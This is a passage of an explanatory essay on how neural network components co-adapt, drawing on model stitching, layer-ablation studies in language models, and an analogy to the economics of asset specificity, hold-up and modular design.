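Without an adapter, the error was above 99 per cent, which puts the index above 56 points out of a possible 57, so partner dependence was almost total. For the best substitute at layer 4, the adapter removed about 95 per cent of this dependence. Most of the incompatibility was in format. The 22 points that remained for the places network at layer 5 probably reflect features that suit places better than objects.

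Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) developed the method further in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. They define the stitching penalty as

min_s L(A_upper ∘ s ∘ B_lower) − L(A)

where L is the error, A_upper and B_lower are the two halves, and s is the adapter. The symbol ∘ means that the output of each part goes into the part on its left. This is the index with an adapter, using error instead of accuracy.

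The adapter has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the missing computation itself. Retraining the whole upper half has this problem, and can make a trained lower half and a random one look equally good. Some adapter is still needed, because joining the halves directly fails even for two copies of the same network whose units are in a different order. To check that their adapters were simple enough, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained lower half to a trained upper half. The stitched network performed much worse, especially when the halves were joined at deeper layers, so the adapters were not learning the missing layers' computation.

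Swapping in layers from another network lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points on small colour photographs when the networks differed only in their random starting weights and training samples. The loss was at most about 5 points on ImageNet when one network was trained with labels and the other had learned its features without them. Some swaps improved accuracy; for example, a network trained on 10,000 images did better with lower layers from one trained on 25,000. Bansal and colleagues see this as evidence against a "snowflakes" scenario, in which every trained network has its own incompatible internals.

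These small penalties are compatible with the fragile co-adaptation in the middle of Yosinski and colleagues' networks, because gradient descent had more to learn in the earlier experiment. In stitching, the upper half already works and only a translation has to be learned, whereas Yosinski and colleagues had to train several upper layers from scratch. A component can therefore be easy to connect to another trained partner but hard to train a new partner for.

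Successful stitching shows that the lower half contains the information the upper half needs, in a form that a simple adapter can translate. It does not show that the halves are interchangeable, since they may fail completely without the adapter. It also does not show that the two networks represent the same concepts. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an objection that success may largely reflect how representations cluster. If both networks place images of each class close together, an adapter could match one set of clusters to the other, even if the networks rely on different features.

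Failed stitching can also mislead, because the fault may lie in how the adapter was trained. Mai and colleagues joined two large vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, which had been trained on different data with different objectives. When they joined the models after layer 2 and trained the adapter directly on the task, accuracy was 25.1 per cent, compared with 53.5 per cent for SigLIP2 alone with a simple classifier on top. When they first trained the adapter to reproduce SigLIP2's final features and then trained it on the task, accuracy rose to 51.7 per cent. This reduced the gap from 28 points to 2, although the two halves had not changed.

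The stitched model reached 71.8 per cent when the join came after layer 22, which would make the index negative. This comparison is unfair because the adapter also trains on the task and can learn part of it, so Mai and colleagues inserted the same adapter into each original model as a control. The stitched models still did better, so each original model had apparently learned something useful that the other lacked.

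### Removing and reordering layers in language models

Language models tolerate much cruder interventions, partly because of how their layers connect. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream:

x_(i+1) = x_i + c_i

where x_i is the total that reaches layer i and c_i is that layer's contribution. If an experimenter deletes the layer, the next one still receives everything that earlier layers wrote. In AlexNet, each layer receives only the output of the one before, so there is no such bypass. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes earlier work in which image networks with these bypasses withstood the deletion of layers and networks without them did not. In its own test on a transformer, only the first layer was crucial.

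In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight models. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy without retraining.

Deleting a layer and moving it test different things. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares deleting a layer, overwriting it with a copy of another, and swapping the positions of two layers. Deletion leaves the layer's partners with no substitute. The paper measures the effect of deletion by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, deleting layer 17 raised perplexity by 2.5 per cent and deleting layer 6 raised it by 73.9 per cent, a difference that an average over layers would hide. Deleting the best choice of five layers raised perplexity by 45.4 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 57.2 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

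Training a small set of added weights for 200 steps reversed 48 to 60 per cent of the increase that the deletions had caused in Qwen3-8B. Garcia subtracted the improvement that came simply from training on similar text, which would otherwise have inflated these figures.

In every pair of layers that Garcia tested, swapping the two changed the model's predictions less than overwriting one with the other, partly because both layers still run after a swap, while overwriting removes one layer's computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, most layers could replace a neighbour with little effect on predictions, but no pair in Qwen3-8B met even a looser standard. The gap between the effects of swapping and overwriting also grew as two smaller models trained. This may mean that layers take on more distinct jobs as they learn, but some growth was to be expected because untrained layers have no distinct jobs.

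*Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) supports the view that middle layers do different work but use a common format. Running them in reverse or random order degraded performance gradually, and less than skipping them did. They could still contribute when their input came from different layers than in training.

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that swapping single layers reduces accuracy only slightly, except near the input, but that the accuracy of ordinary models falls quickly as the swapped blocks get longer. Swapping blocks of eight middle layers reduced ordinary models to chance. Models that had started shallow and gained layers during training still did better than chance, so the way a network grows can affect how much its parts depend on their order.

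The position of a component can matter more than its type. Falcon-H1 combines attention with state-space components, which are another way of carrying information along a text. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that deleting all the state-space components in the first third of the model's layers cut its MMLU score from 56.8 to 25.5 per cent, about what guessing would give, while deleting those in the last third left it at 53.8.

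Format is also a problem when layers are moved between models. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) copied single blocks from a model trained on stories into models trained on code, without an adapter, and found almost no effect on the property it measured. This result can't show that the copied blocks contained nothing useful, because they received signals in an unfamiliar format and scale. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes how a computation can start in one language model and finish in another, using a learned adapter between their residual streams.

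### Generality, redundancy or repair?

A network may tolerate the loss or replacement of a component for different reasons, only one of which is that the component is general. A component is general if many partners can use its output, and one can test this by moving it and checking whether it still helps. The early layers of image classifiers still helped when moved to newly trained partners, and the middle layers of transformers still helped to some extent when moved without retraining.

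If two components are redundant, the network tolerates losing one because the other already does the same job, though the lost component may be useless to any other partner. Deleting both should then do more harm than the sum of deleting each alone. In GPT-2-Medium, Garcia found that deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 separately raised perplexity by 5.1, 6.5 and 5.4 per cent, a total of 17.0 per cent, whereas deleting all three together raised it by 22.3 per cent. This fits redundancy, but it fits equally well with Garcia's alternative explanation that each deletion slightly distorts the input to the remaining layers, which may make further deletions more harmful.

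Repair means that another component changes its activity after the damage. In *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. The effect also occurred in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be its only cause. To detect repair, an experimenter can repeat the ablation while holding the other components at their pre-ablation activity. If this does more damage than the first ablation, the other components had been compensating.

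Components that provide repair can look useless in an intact network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines the attention heads of GPT-2 small, the units within its attention layers that copy information between tokens. Three heads are mainly responsible for copying a name to the end of a sentence, and earlier research had identified eight backups. Ranking heads by the damage from silencing each one in the intact model barely picked out the backups, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much more each one mattered after the three main heads were removed scored 0.94.

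A network can appear to repair damage even when none of its parts is responding to the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some heads always oppose others, even in the intact model. Suppose one head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later head always subtracts half of whatever the first one adds, so the total is 1.5. Without the first head, the second subtracts nothing and the total is 0. The score has fallen by only 1.5 although the missing head was contributing 3, so half the damage seems to have been repaired, but the second head has followed the same rule throughout. Holding the second head at its normal activity would not reveal this, because the total would then fall by the full 3, and the difference between the two drops would be mistaken for repair.

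Both mechanisms can operate at once. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) silenced ten heads of Pythia-410M one after another. Backup heads contributed more, and the heads that normally suppressed the copied information gradually stopped doing so.

Whole layers also oppose one another. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions of neighbouring layers' contributions to the residual stream, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). In five of seven model families, each layer partly cancelled the one before, with an average similarity of about −0.2. This pattern was absent early in training and strengthened as training continued, so it is a learned dependence on a particular neighbour.

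Patrawala and colleagues then varied how much of a layer's contribution reached the next one. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it made the next layer's output point partly in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially in the early layers. This looks more like compensation than proportional opposition, since removing the contribution left the next layer nothing to oppose. They caution that removing a contribution entirely puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the compensation may have a separate cause.

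GPT-2 and Phi were the two families without the pattern, possibly because those architectures use dropout. This would fit the two-unit calculation in the previous section, where dropout heavily penalised a pair of large, opposing contributions. Training otherwise identical models with and without dropout would test this explanation.

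## Do co-adapted components behave like specific assets?

The index of partner dependence compares how well a component performs with its original partner and with the best substitute. Economists make almost the same comparison when they ask why some firms buy their suppliers while others only sign contracts with them. They call an asset specific if it loses value when moved from its present use or partner to the next best one. In their theory, high specificity is a reason to put two assets under one owner, because separate owners have conflicting interests. A network trained on a single loss has no such conflict, so the theory does not explain why its parts fuse.

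### Quasi-rents and hold-up

Suppose a machine is worth 100 to its present customer and 30 to the next best one. Before building it, the owner could choose among many customers. Once it is built, the customer can insist on a lower price, and the owner does better by accepting anything above 30 than by walking away. Economists call this pressure hold-up, and it puts the difference of 70 at risk of renegotiation. Oliver Williamson, the economist most closely associated with asset specificity, stressed the change from many possible partners before the investment to few afterwards.

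In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) define the amount at risk more exactly. An asset's quasi-rent is its value in its present use minus its salvage value. A partner can seize less of it if another user is available, because the owner can then accept that user's offer instead.

Their example is a printing press that a publisher rents for $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run, and its purchase cost works out to $4,000 a day, so the owner breaks even. Moved elsewhere, the press would bring in $1,000 a day. The quasi-rent is therefore 5,500 − 1,500 − 1,000 = $3,000 a day. A second publisher would pay $3,500 a day to use the press where it stands, so the first can seize at most 5,500 − 3,500 = $2,000. At a rent of $3,500, the owner loses $2,000 a day but would lose $3,000 by moving the press. Without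 the second publisher, the first could seize the whole $3,000.

The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that misses a day's printing loses a lot of money, so the owner might invent a breakdown and ask for more than $5,500. Klein and colleagues use this risk to explain why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't. A book's printing can be delayed, and presses anywhere in the United States can do it, so no press is specific to one book publisher.

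The threat of hold-up can prevent a worthwhile investment even if nobody carries it out. Suppose the machine worth 100 within the relationship and 30 outside it costs 80 to build, and the owner expects renegotiation to split the difference of 70 equally. The owner would receive 30 + 35 = 65 and lose 15, so they don't build it, although the two parties together would have gained 20. A single owner of both businesses would compare 100 with 80 and build it.

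A long-term contract can also protect the investment. The courts may enforce it, or the threat of losing future business may deter cheating. Klein and colleagues assume that as assets become more specific, the cost of such contracts generally rises faster than the cost of common ownership. Their prediction that specific assets will tend to have one owner depends on this assumption, since a cheap and watertight contract would protect the investment just as well.

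### Car parts and Fisher Body

Monteverde and Teece (1982), in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, tested a version of the theory on data from American carmakers. They extended it to cover know-how, because developing a component teaches a supplier skills that are costly to transfer to anyone else. Results from a probit model, which estimates how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome depends on other factors, supported their view that these skills help determine where a firm's boundaries should lie.

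This is evidence of an association, but not of how it arises. *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (2007), a survey of the evidence, reports that simple models capture most of the comparative statics (predictions that more of one thing goes with more of another) that empirical researchers have focused on. A study can confirm that specificity and integration go together without observing any hold-up.

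The best-known case study is General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body, which made car bodies. In 1919 the industry was moving from open wooden bodies to closed metal ones, which required specialised stamping machines. General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher, so Fisher could invest without fearing that its customer would leave. The contract set the price at cost plus 17.6 per cent, where cost excluded interest on capital.

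The contract protected Fisher but exposed General Motors. Demand for closed bodies grew greatly, and Fisher produced many more bodies per unit of capital. The fixed percentage still gave Fisher the same margin on each body, so General Motors came to think it was paying too much. Fisher also refused to build plants next to General Motors' assembly plants, an investment that would have been highly specific to General Motors. Klein and colleagues say General Motors found the relationship intolerable by 1924 and completed a merger in 1926.

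Klein (1988) returned to the case in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* and again explained the merger mainly by hold-up. Critics, including Ronald Coase, whose work on the firm had inspired the theory, later disputed that Fisher had held General Motors up at all. Some argued that the firms merged to coordinate production and secure the Fisher brothers' talents. The merger of these two closely matched firms is therefore weak evidence for hold-up, since coordination alone might have been reason enough to merge.

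### Translating the terms

The economic terms have fairly natural counterparts in a neural network.

| Economics | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Asset | Component, such as a layer or a group of units |
| Specificity | Partner dependence |
| Cost of converting an asset for a new user | Cost of training an adapter |
| Investment in one relationship | Training alongside one partner |
| Common ownership | A shared loss |
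| Market | A supply of changing partners |
| Renegotiation | No counterpart under a shared loss |

Economists' way of measuring asset specificity applies well to networks. In Lenc and Vedaldi's stitching experiment, most of the components' dependence on their original partners disappeared once an adapter translated the signals. An economist would also distinguish a machine that is useless to anyone else from one that needs a new plug. Suppose a machine is worth 100 to its current customer and 30 to another customer as it stands, but 97 to that other customer after a conversion costing 5. The owner could still get 92 by switching customers, so only 8 is at risk.

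The experiment also shows that specificity can arise differently in manufacturing and in neural networks. A manufacturer makes a die for one car model because that model needs it, but the private format of a network's layer may serve no purpose. Many formats work equally well inside one network, training arrives at one of them, and the loss does not reward matching another network's format. High partner dependence is therefore not evidence that the two parts benefited from becoming specific to each other.

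### Why a shared loss rules out hold-up

Hold-up requires two parties with separate payoffs, and at least one must be able to gain by withholding something from the other. Gradient descent on one loss meets neither condition. It changes the weights of both components to lower the same loss, so neither component has a separate payoff that could increase if it contributed less. If component A contributed less and this raised the loss, the next gradient would push its weights back.

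Patrawala and colleagues found layers in language models that partly cancel one another. Training changed these layers to reduce the same prediction error, so when one layer corrects another's output, the correction is a step in a joint calculation, even when the two point in opposite directions.

A shared loss unites a network's parts more completely than any real firm can unite its employees, because the weights that hold the network's know-how have no interests of their own. Klein and colleagues point out that integration doesn't abolish contracting problems, because the people inside a company still have their own interests. A firm can buy a machine, but an employee who alone knows how to maintain it can still demand higher pay. This limits what common ownership could do about the know-how that Monteverde and Teece studied.

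Networks trained on one loss are never exposed to hold-up, so the economic reason for integration doesn't apply to them. The 70 in the example still matters if a component may have to work with a different partner, because that is how much it would lose in the change.

Suppose training could produce either the specific component, worth 100 with its present partner and 30 with another, or a general one worth 90 with both. If the partner changes with probability p, the specific component is worth 100 − 70p on average. The general one is better when

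100 − 70p < 90, or p > 1/7

When the partner changes more than about 14 per cent of the time, a shared loss covering all these cases favours the general component, even without any threats. Ferrari and Pesaresi (2025) model a similar choice in supply chains, where producers decide how far to specialise their inputs. Specialised inputs are worth more in normal times but take longer to replace.

### Which comes first, specificity or the shared loss?

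In the standard economic account, specific assets expose their owners to hold-up, and the owners respond by integrating. In a network, the parts share a loss from the first training step, when the weights are random and no part has adapted to another. The causal order is therefore more likely the reverse, with the shared loss making specific investment safe and so leading to co-adaptation.

The machine that costs 80 shows why. Separate owners don't build it because the builder would receive only 65 of the 100. A common owner does build it, so integration makes the assets more specific. Gradient descent is like the common owner. It adapts one component to another whenever this lowers the joint loss, and the component's value in other uses matters only if training includes those uses.

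Klein and colleagues recognise this effect in firms, where parties who fear being locked in make less specific investments. They add in a note that the amount of specific investment depends partly on transaction costs and is not fixed by technology. This also makes the car industry data harder to interpret. Carmakers may integrate where know-how is specific, or know-how may become more specific where carmakers have already integrated, and either would produce an association between the two.

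Training components on a shared loss can make them co-adapt, but does not always do so. The experts in EMO came to depend on a particular pool size when Wang and colleagues fixed that size in training, but much less so when they varied it. Both versions minimised a shared loss, so the shared loss cannot explain the difference. Variation in which experts work together can probably explain it, though changing the pool size also changes how much of the model each document uses.

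A cleaner test would be to train identical components under one loss, half with a fixed partner and half with partners drawn from a pool, and then measure partner dependence with and without an adapter. If the shared loss is enough to cause co-adaptation, both groups should show it. If the shared loss only removes an obstacle to co-adaptation, partner dependence should be much lower in the components trained with a pool of partners.

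### Ownership and interfaces

The analogy can also confuse ownership boundaries, which separate assets that different people control, with modular boundaries, which separate parts that exchange little with each other. Common ownership removes the ownership boundary but may leave the modular one, because one owner can run a modular design.

When Ford bought the spark plug maker Autolite, the plug and the engine came under one owner even though the interface between them was simple. Klein and colleagues note that spark plugs seem easy to standardise across different cars, so specificity can't explain why Ford wanted to own the manufacturer. A company can also own most of another company's shares without controlling it. General Motors bought 60 per cent of Fisher Body in 1919, but according to Klein and colleagues, the Fisher brothers kept complete control of the company until the merger.

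Management researchers have studied whether the two boundaries tend to coincide. The "mirroring hypothesis" holds that an organisation's structure matches that of its products, so that modular products go with modular organisations. Miraglia (2014), in *Systems Architectures and Innovation*, cites evidence that the two match closely, but also work showing that they don't match exactly, because the boundaries of what a firm knows differ from those of what it produces. For example, a systems company may need to understand components it buys from others.

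In networks, the loss corresponds to control and the weights correspond to the interface. The modular retina networks that evolved under a penalty for connections had a single fitness measure for the whole network, and so did the non-modular ones. We therefore can't predict whether a network will be modular from whether its parts share a loss. An analogy for the wiring must explain why designers choose many or few connections within a system they already control.

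### Parts made for one another

Melissa Schilling's general theory of modular systems (2000) comes closer because it concerns the parts of a system and doesn't require them to have different owners. She treats modularity as the degree to which components can be separated and recombined. Modularity in this sense includes both how tightly the components are coupled and how far the system's rules allow mixing and matching.

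In her account, systems become more integrated when their components work better because they were made for one another, a property she calls synergistic specificity. They become more modular when the available inputs vary and users demand different things, because recombining the same components can then serve many needs. Personal computers, for example, began as all-in-one machines, but later users could assemble them from different makers' parts.

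Unlike asset specificity, synergistic specificity requires that the specific pair work better than a pair of standard parts would. A die that loses most of its value away from one carmaker is a specific asset, even if a standard die would have done the job equally well. In the earlier numerical example, the synergy is the 10 points by which the specific component beats the general one with its present partner, and the specificity is the 70 points it loses with another. A network can have high specificity but no synergy. The two layers of the rotated copying network depend on each other's format, yet their joint output is no better than that of the modular network.

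Some tangled networks benefit from their tangling. For example, the tangled EQ circuit needs one gate fewer than the modular one, which is a synergy when extra gates are a disadvantage.

Miraglia objects to placing modularity and integration at opposite ends of one scale, as this theory does. He thinks the two can coexist, and draws on an older definition of integration as achieving "unity of effort" among subsystems. The objection fits neural networks well, because a shared loss gives even a modular network unity of effort, and language models contain both neurons that matter mainly for one domain and neurons that nearly every task needs. Schilling's forces remain useful if we apply them to particular connections and leave open whether the whole system must become more or less modular.

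### The option value of modules

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark's study of the computer industry, *Design Rules* (2000), explains why a modular design can be worth more than an equally good integrated one. A designer who can replace one module without redesigning the rest has an option, the right but not the obligation to make a change. Trying a new module costs something, but if it turns out worse, the designer keeps the old one.

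Suppose a system has two parts, and a redesign of either part is equally likely to raise the system's value by 1 or lower it by 1. If the parts are modules, the designer can keep each improvement and reject each failure, so each part adds 0.5 on average, for a total of 1. If the parts are inseparable, the designer must accept or reject both changes together. The total change is +2 a quarter of the time, 0 half the time and −2 a quarter of the time, so rejecting the failures gives an average gain of only 0.5.

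The advantage of splitting a system into modules grows with the number of parts. If the value of each redesign follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, the average gain from keeping only improvements is about 0.4σ. For N modules, the total is 0.4σN. For N inseparable parts, the combined change has a standard deviation of σ√N, so the gain is 0.4σ√N. Splitting the system therefore multiplies the value of one round of experiments by √N, or by three for nine parts. This assumes that the parts contribute independently. The work of setting up interfaces and any performance lost by giving up synergy reduce the advantage.

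Kashtan and Alon's circuits fit this account closely. Their modular circuit needed an extra gate to have the option of switching easily between AND and OR. Under a fixed goal the circuit never uses this option, so selection for small circuits should remove the gate, and it did. The circuits that evolved with local extinctions similarly needed their extra gate to have the option of adapting to new places.

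But the calculation assumes a search that accepts or rejects changes all together. Evolution works like this, because selection acts on the whole organism with all its mutations. Gradient descent computes a separate slope for every weight. For small steps, the effects of the changes are roughly additive, so it can move one weight up and another down without testing them together. In the two-part example, it would tend to take the improvement in one part and avoid the damage in the other, even though a designer who sees only the total can't separate the two. Modules should therefore have less option value during gradient descent than during evolution. They may regain it when an engineer replaces a whole component, because the engineer has to accept or reject all of its changes together.

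### Predictions and findings

The accounts make different predictions about the pressures experimenters have tried. The predictions in the specific-assets column are based on the assumption that all parts share a loss.

| Pressure | Specific assets | Schilling | Baldwin and Clark | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | Parts free to co-adapt; no prediction for wiring | Integration where parts gain from it | No reason to pay for replaceable modules | Often mixed, even without any gain from mixing |
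| Changing goals | No change, since the loss is still shared | Modules, if goals recombine the same parts | Modules, if switching is worth their cost | Modules in some evolved networks, but one replication failed |
| Connection cost | No direct prediction | Modules, if savings exceed the gain from mixing | No option value under a fixed goal | Modules in evolved networks under a fixed goal |
| Dropout | Less specific units and more spare capacity | Units useful in many combinations | No clear prediction | Often higher modularity scores; possible near-copies |

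None of the three accounts fully explains why networks become mixed when goals are fixed. Firms don't merge by accident, so economists look for a benefit that explains each merger, but networks can become mixed without any benefit because mixed solutions vastly outnumber modular ones. Schilling's theory doesn't explain the choice between the two copying networks, which perform equally well, and the theory of options can explain only why nothing preserves the modular one. The retina results are even less favourable to synergy as a general explanation, since the mixed networks were slightly less accurate than the modular ones.

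Experiments with changing goals are better evidence for Schilling's account and for Baldwin and Clark's. On both accounts, variety makes modules useful only if the old parts can serve the new demands, which explains why switching between unrelated functions failed to produce modules in Kashtan and Alon's control. The AI Safety Camp team's failed replication counts against both accounts, although they imply that the larger set of goals the team proposed would have a stronger effect.

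The connection-cost experiments show that modules can arise without any option value. In the main retina experiment, the goal never changed, and selection directly favoured networks with lower connection costs. Schilling's account fits this result if saved wiring counts as a benefit of modularity, but the experiment lacked the forces central to her account, varied inputs and varied demands.

A connection cost differs from a transaction cost in ways that matter for the ownership analogy. The transaction costs relevant to a firm's boundary arise in dealings between separate owners, so a merger can avoid them. The penalty in the retina experiment applied to every connection, including those inside a module, and a network could avoid it only by having fewer or shorter connections. The penalty therefore changed how the parts were connected without changing anything comparable to their ownership.

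The economics of specific assets fits dropout best, even though no bargaining takes place. According to Klein and colleagues, a publisher who fears losing a press may keep standby facilities that would otherwise be wasteful, and firms hold larger inventories when supply is uncertain. Dropout creates a similar uncertainty by silencing units at random. Lange and colleagues found signs of near-copies, and Helmbold and Long proved that the best solution can include units that act only when others are missing. In both settings, spare capacity is useful because a supplier or unit may be unavailable. Spare capacity is different from modularity, so the analogy predicts backups better than it predicts a division of labour.

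### When bargaining would return

Hold-up, a bargaining problem, can arise only if components, or their owners, continue to receive separate rewards while they adapt to each other. Separate training alone is not enough. The two halves in a stitching experiment learned from different losses, but the experimenter then froze them and trained the adapter on one task, so neither half could change its behaviour in response to a smaller reward.

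Suppose two learning systems work together, and system A can adapt to B by an amount x. The adaptation raises their joint reward by 8x but costs A x². If both systems train on the joint result, gradient descent maximises

8x − x²

and arrives at x = 4, for a net gain of 16. Now give A half of the joint reward but leave it with the whole cost. Its training maximises 4x − x² and stops at x = 2. The joint gain falls to 16 − 4 = 12.

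This is the underinvestment that economists expect from hold-up, but it occurs without any threat or any foresight by A. A follows its own gradient, which omits half of the benefit. Training A on the joint reward would remove the problem, as common ownership does for the machine that costs 80. A contract could also remove it, for instance by reimbursing A for half the cost. A's training would then maximise 4x − x²/2, which again gives x = 4.

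Full hold-up also requires that one system can withhold its contribution, that the other has adapted in a way that is hard to reverse, and that the reward depends on an agreement they can reopen. Opposed rewards alone don't meet these conditions either. In the simulations of hosts and parasites, each side had its own measure of success, but a host and its parasite had no joint project whose proceeds they could divide.

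The owners of AI systems can face hold-up even when the systems can't. If a company builds a product on another company's model, it may train many small adapters to read that model's internal signals. Suppose the product is worth 100 with this model and 90 with a rival's, and retraining the adapters for the rival's model costs 5. If both suppliers charge the same price at first, the current one can raise its price by up to 15 before switching pays. The adapters' dependence on one model is then asset specificity in the ordinary economic sense, and a long-term contract, a common format or a merger could each reduce the risk of hold-up.
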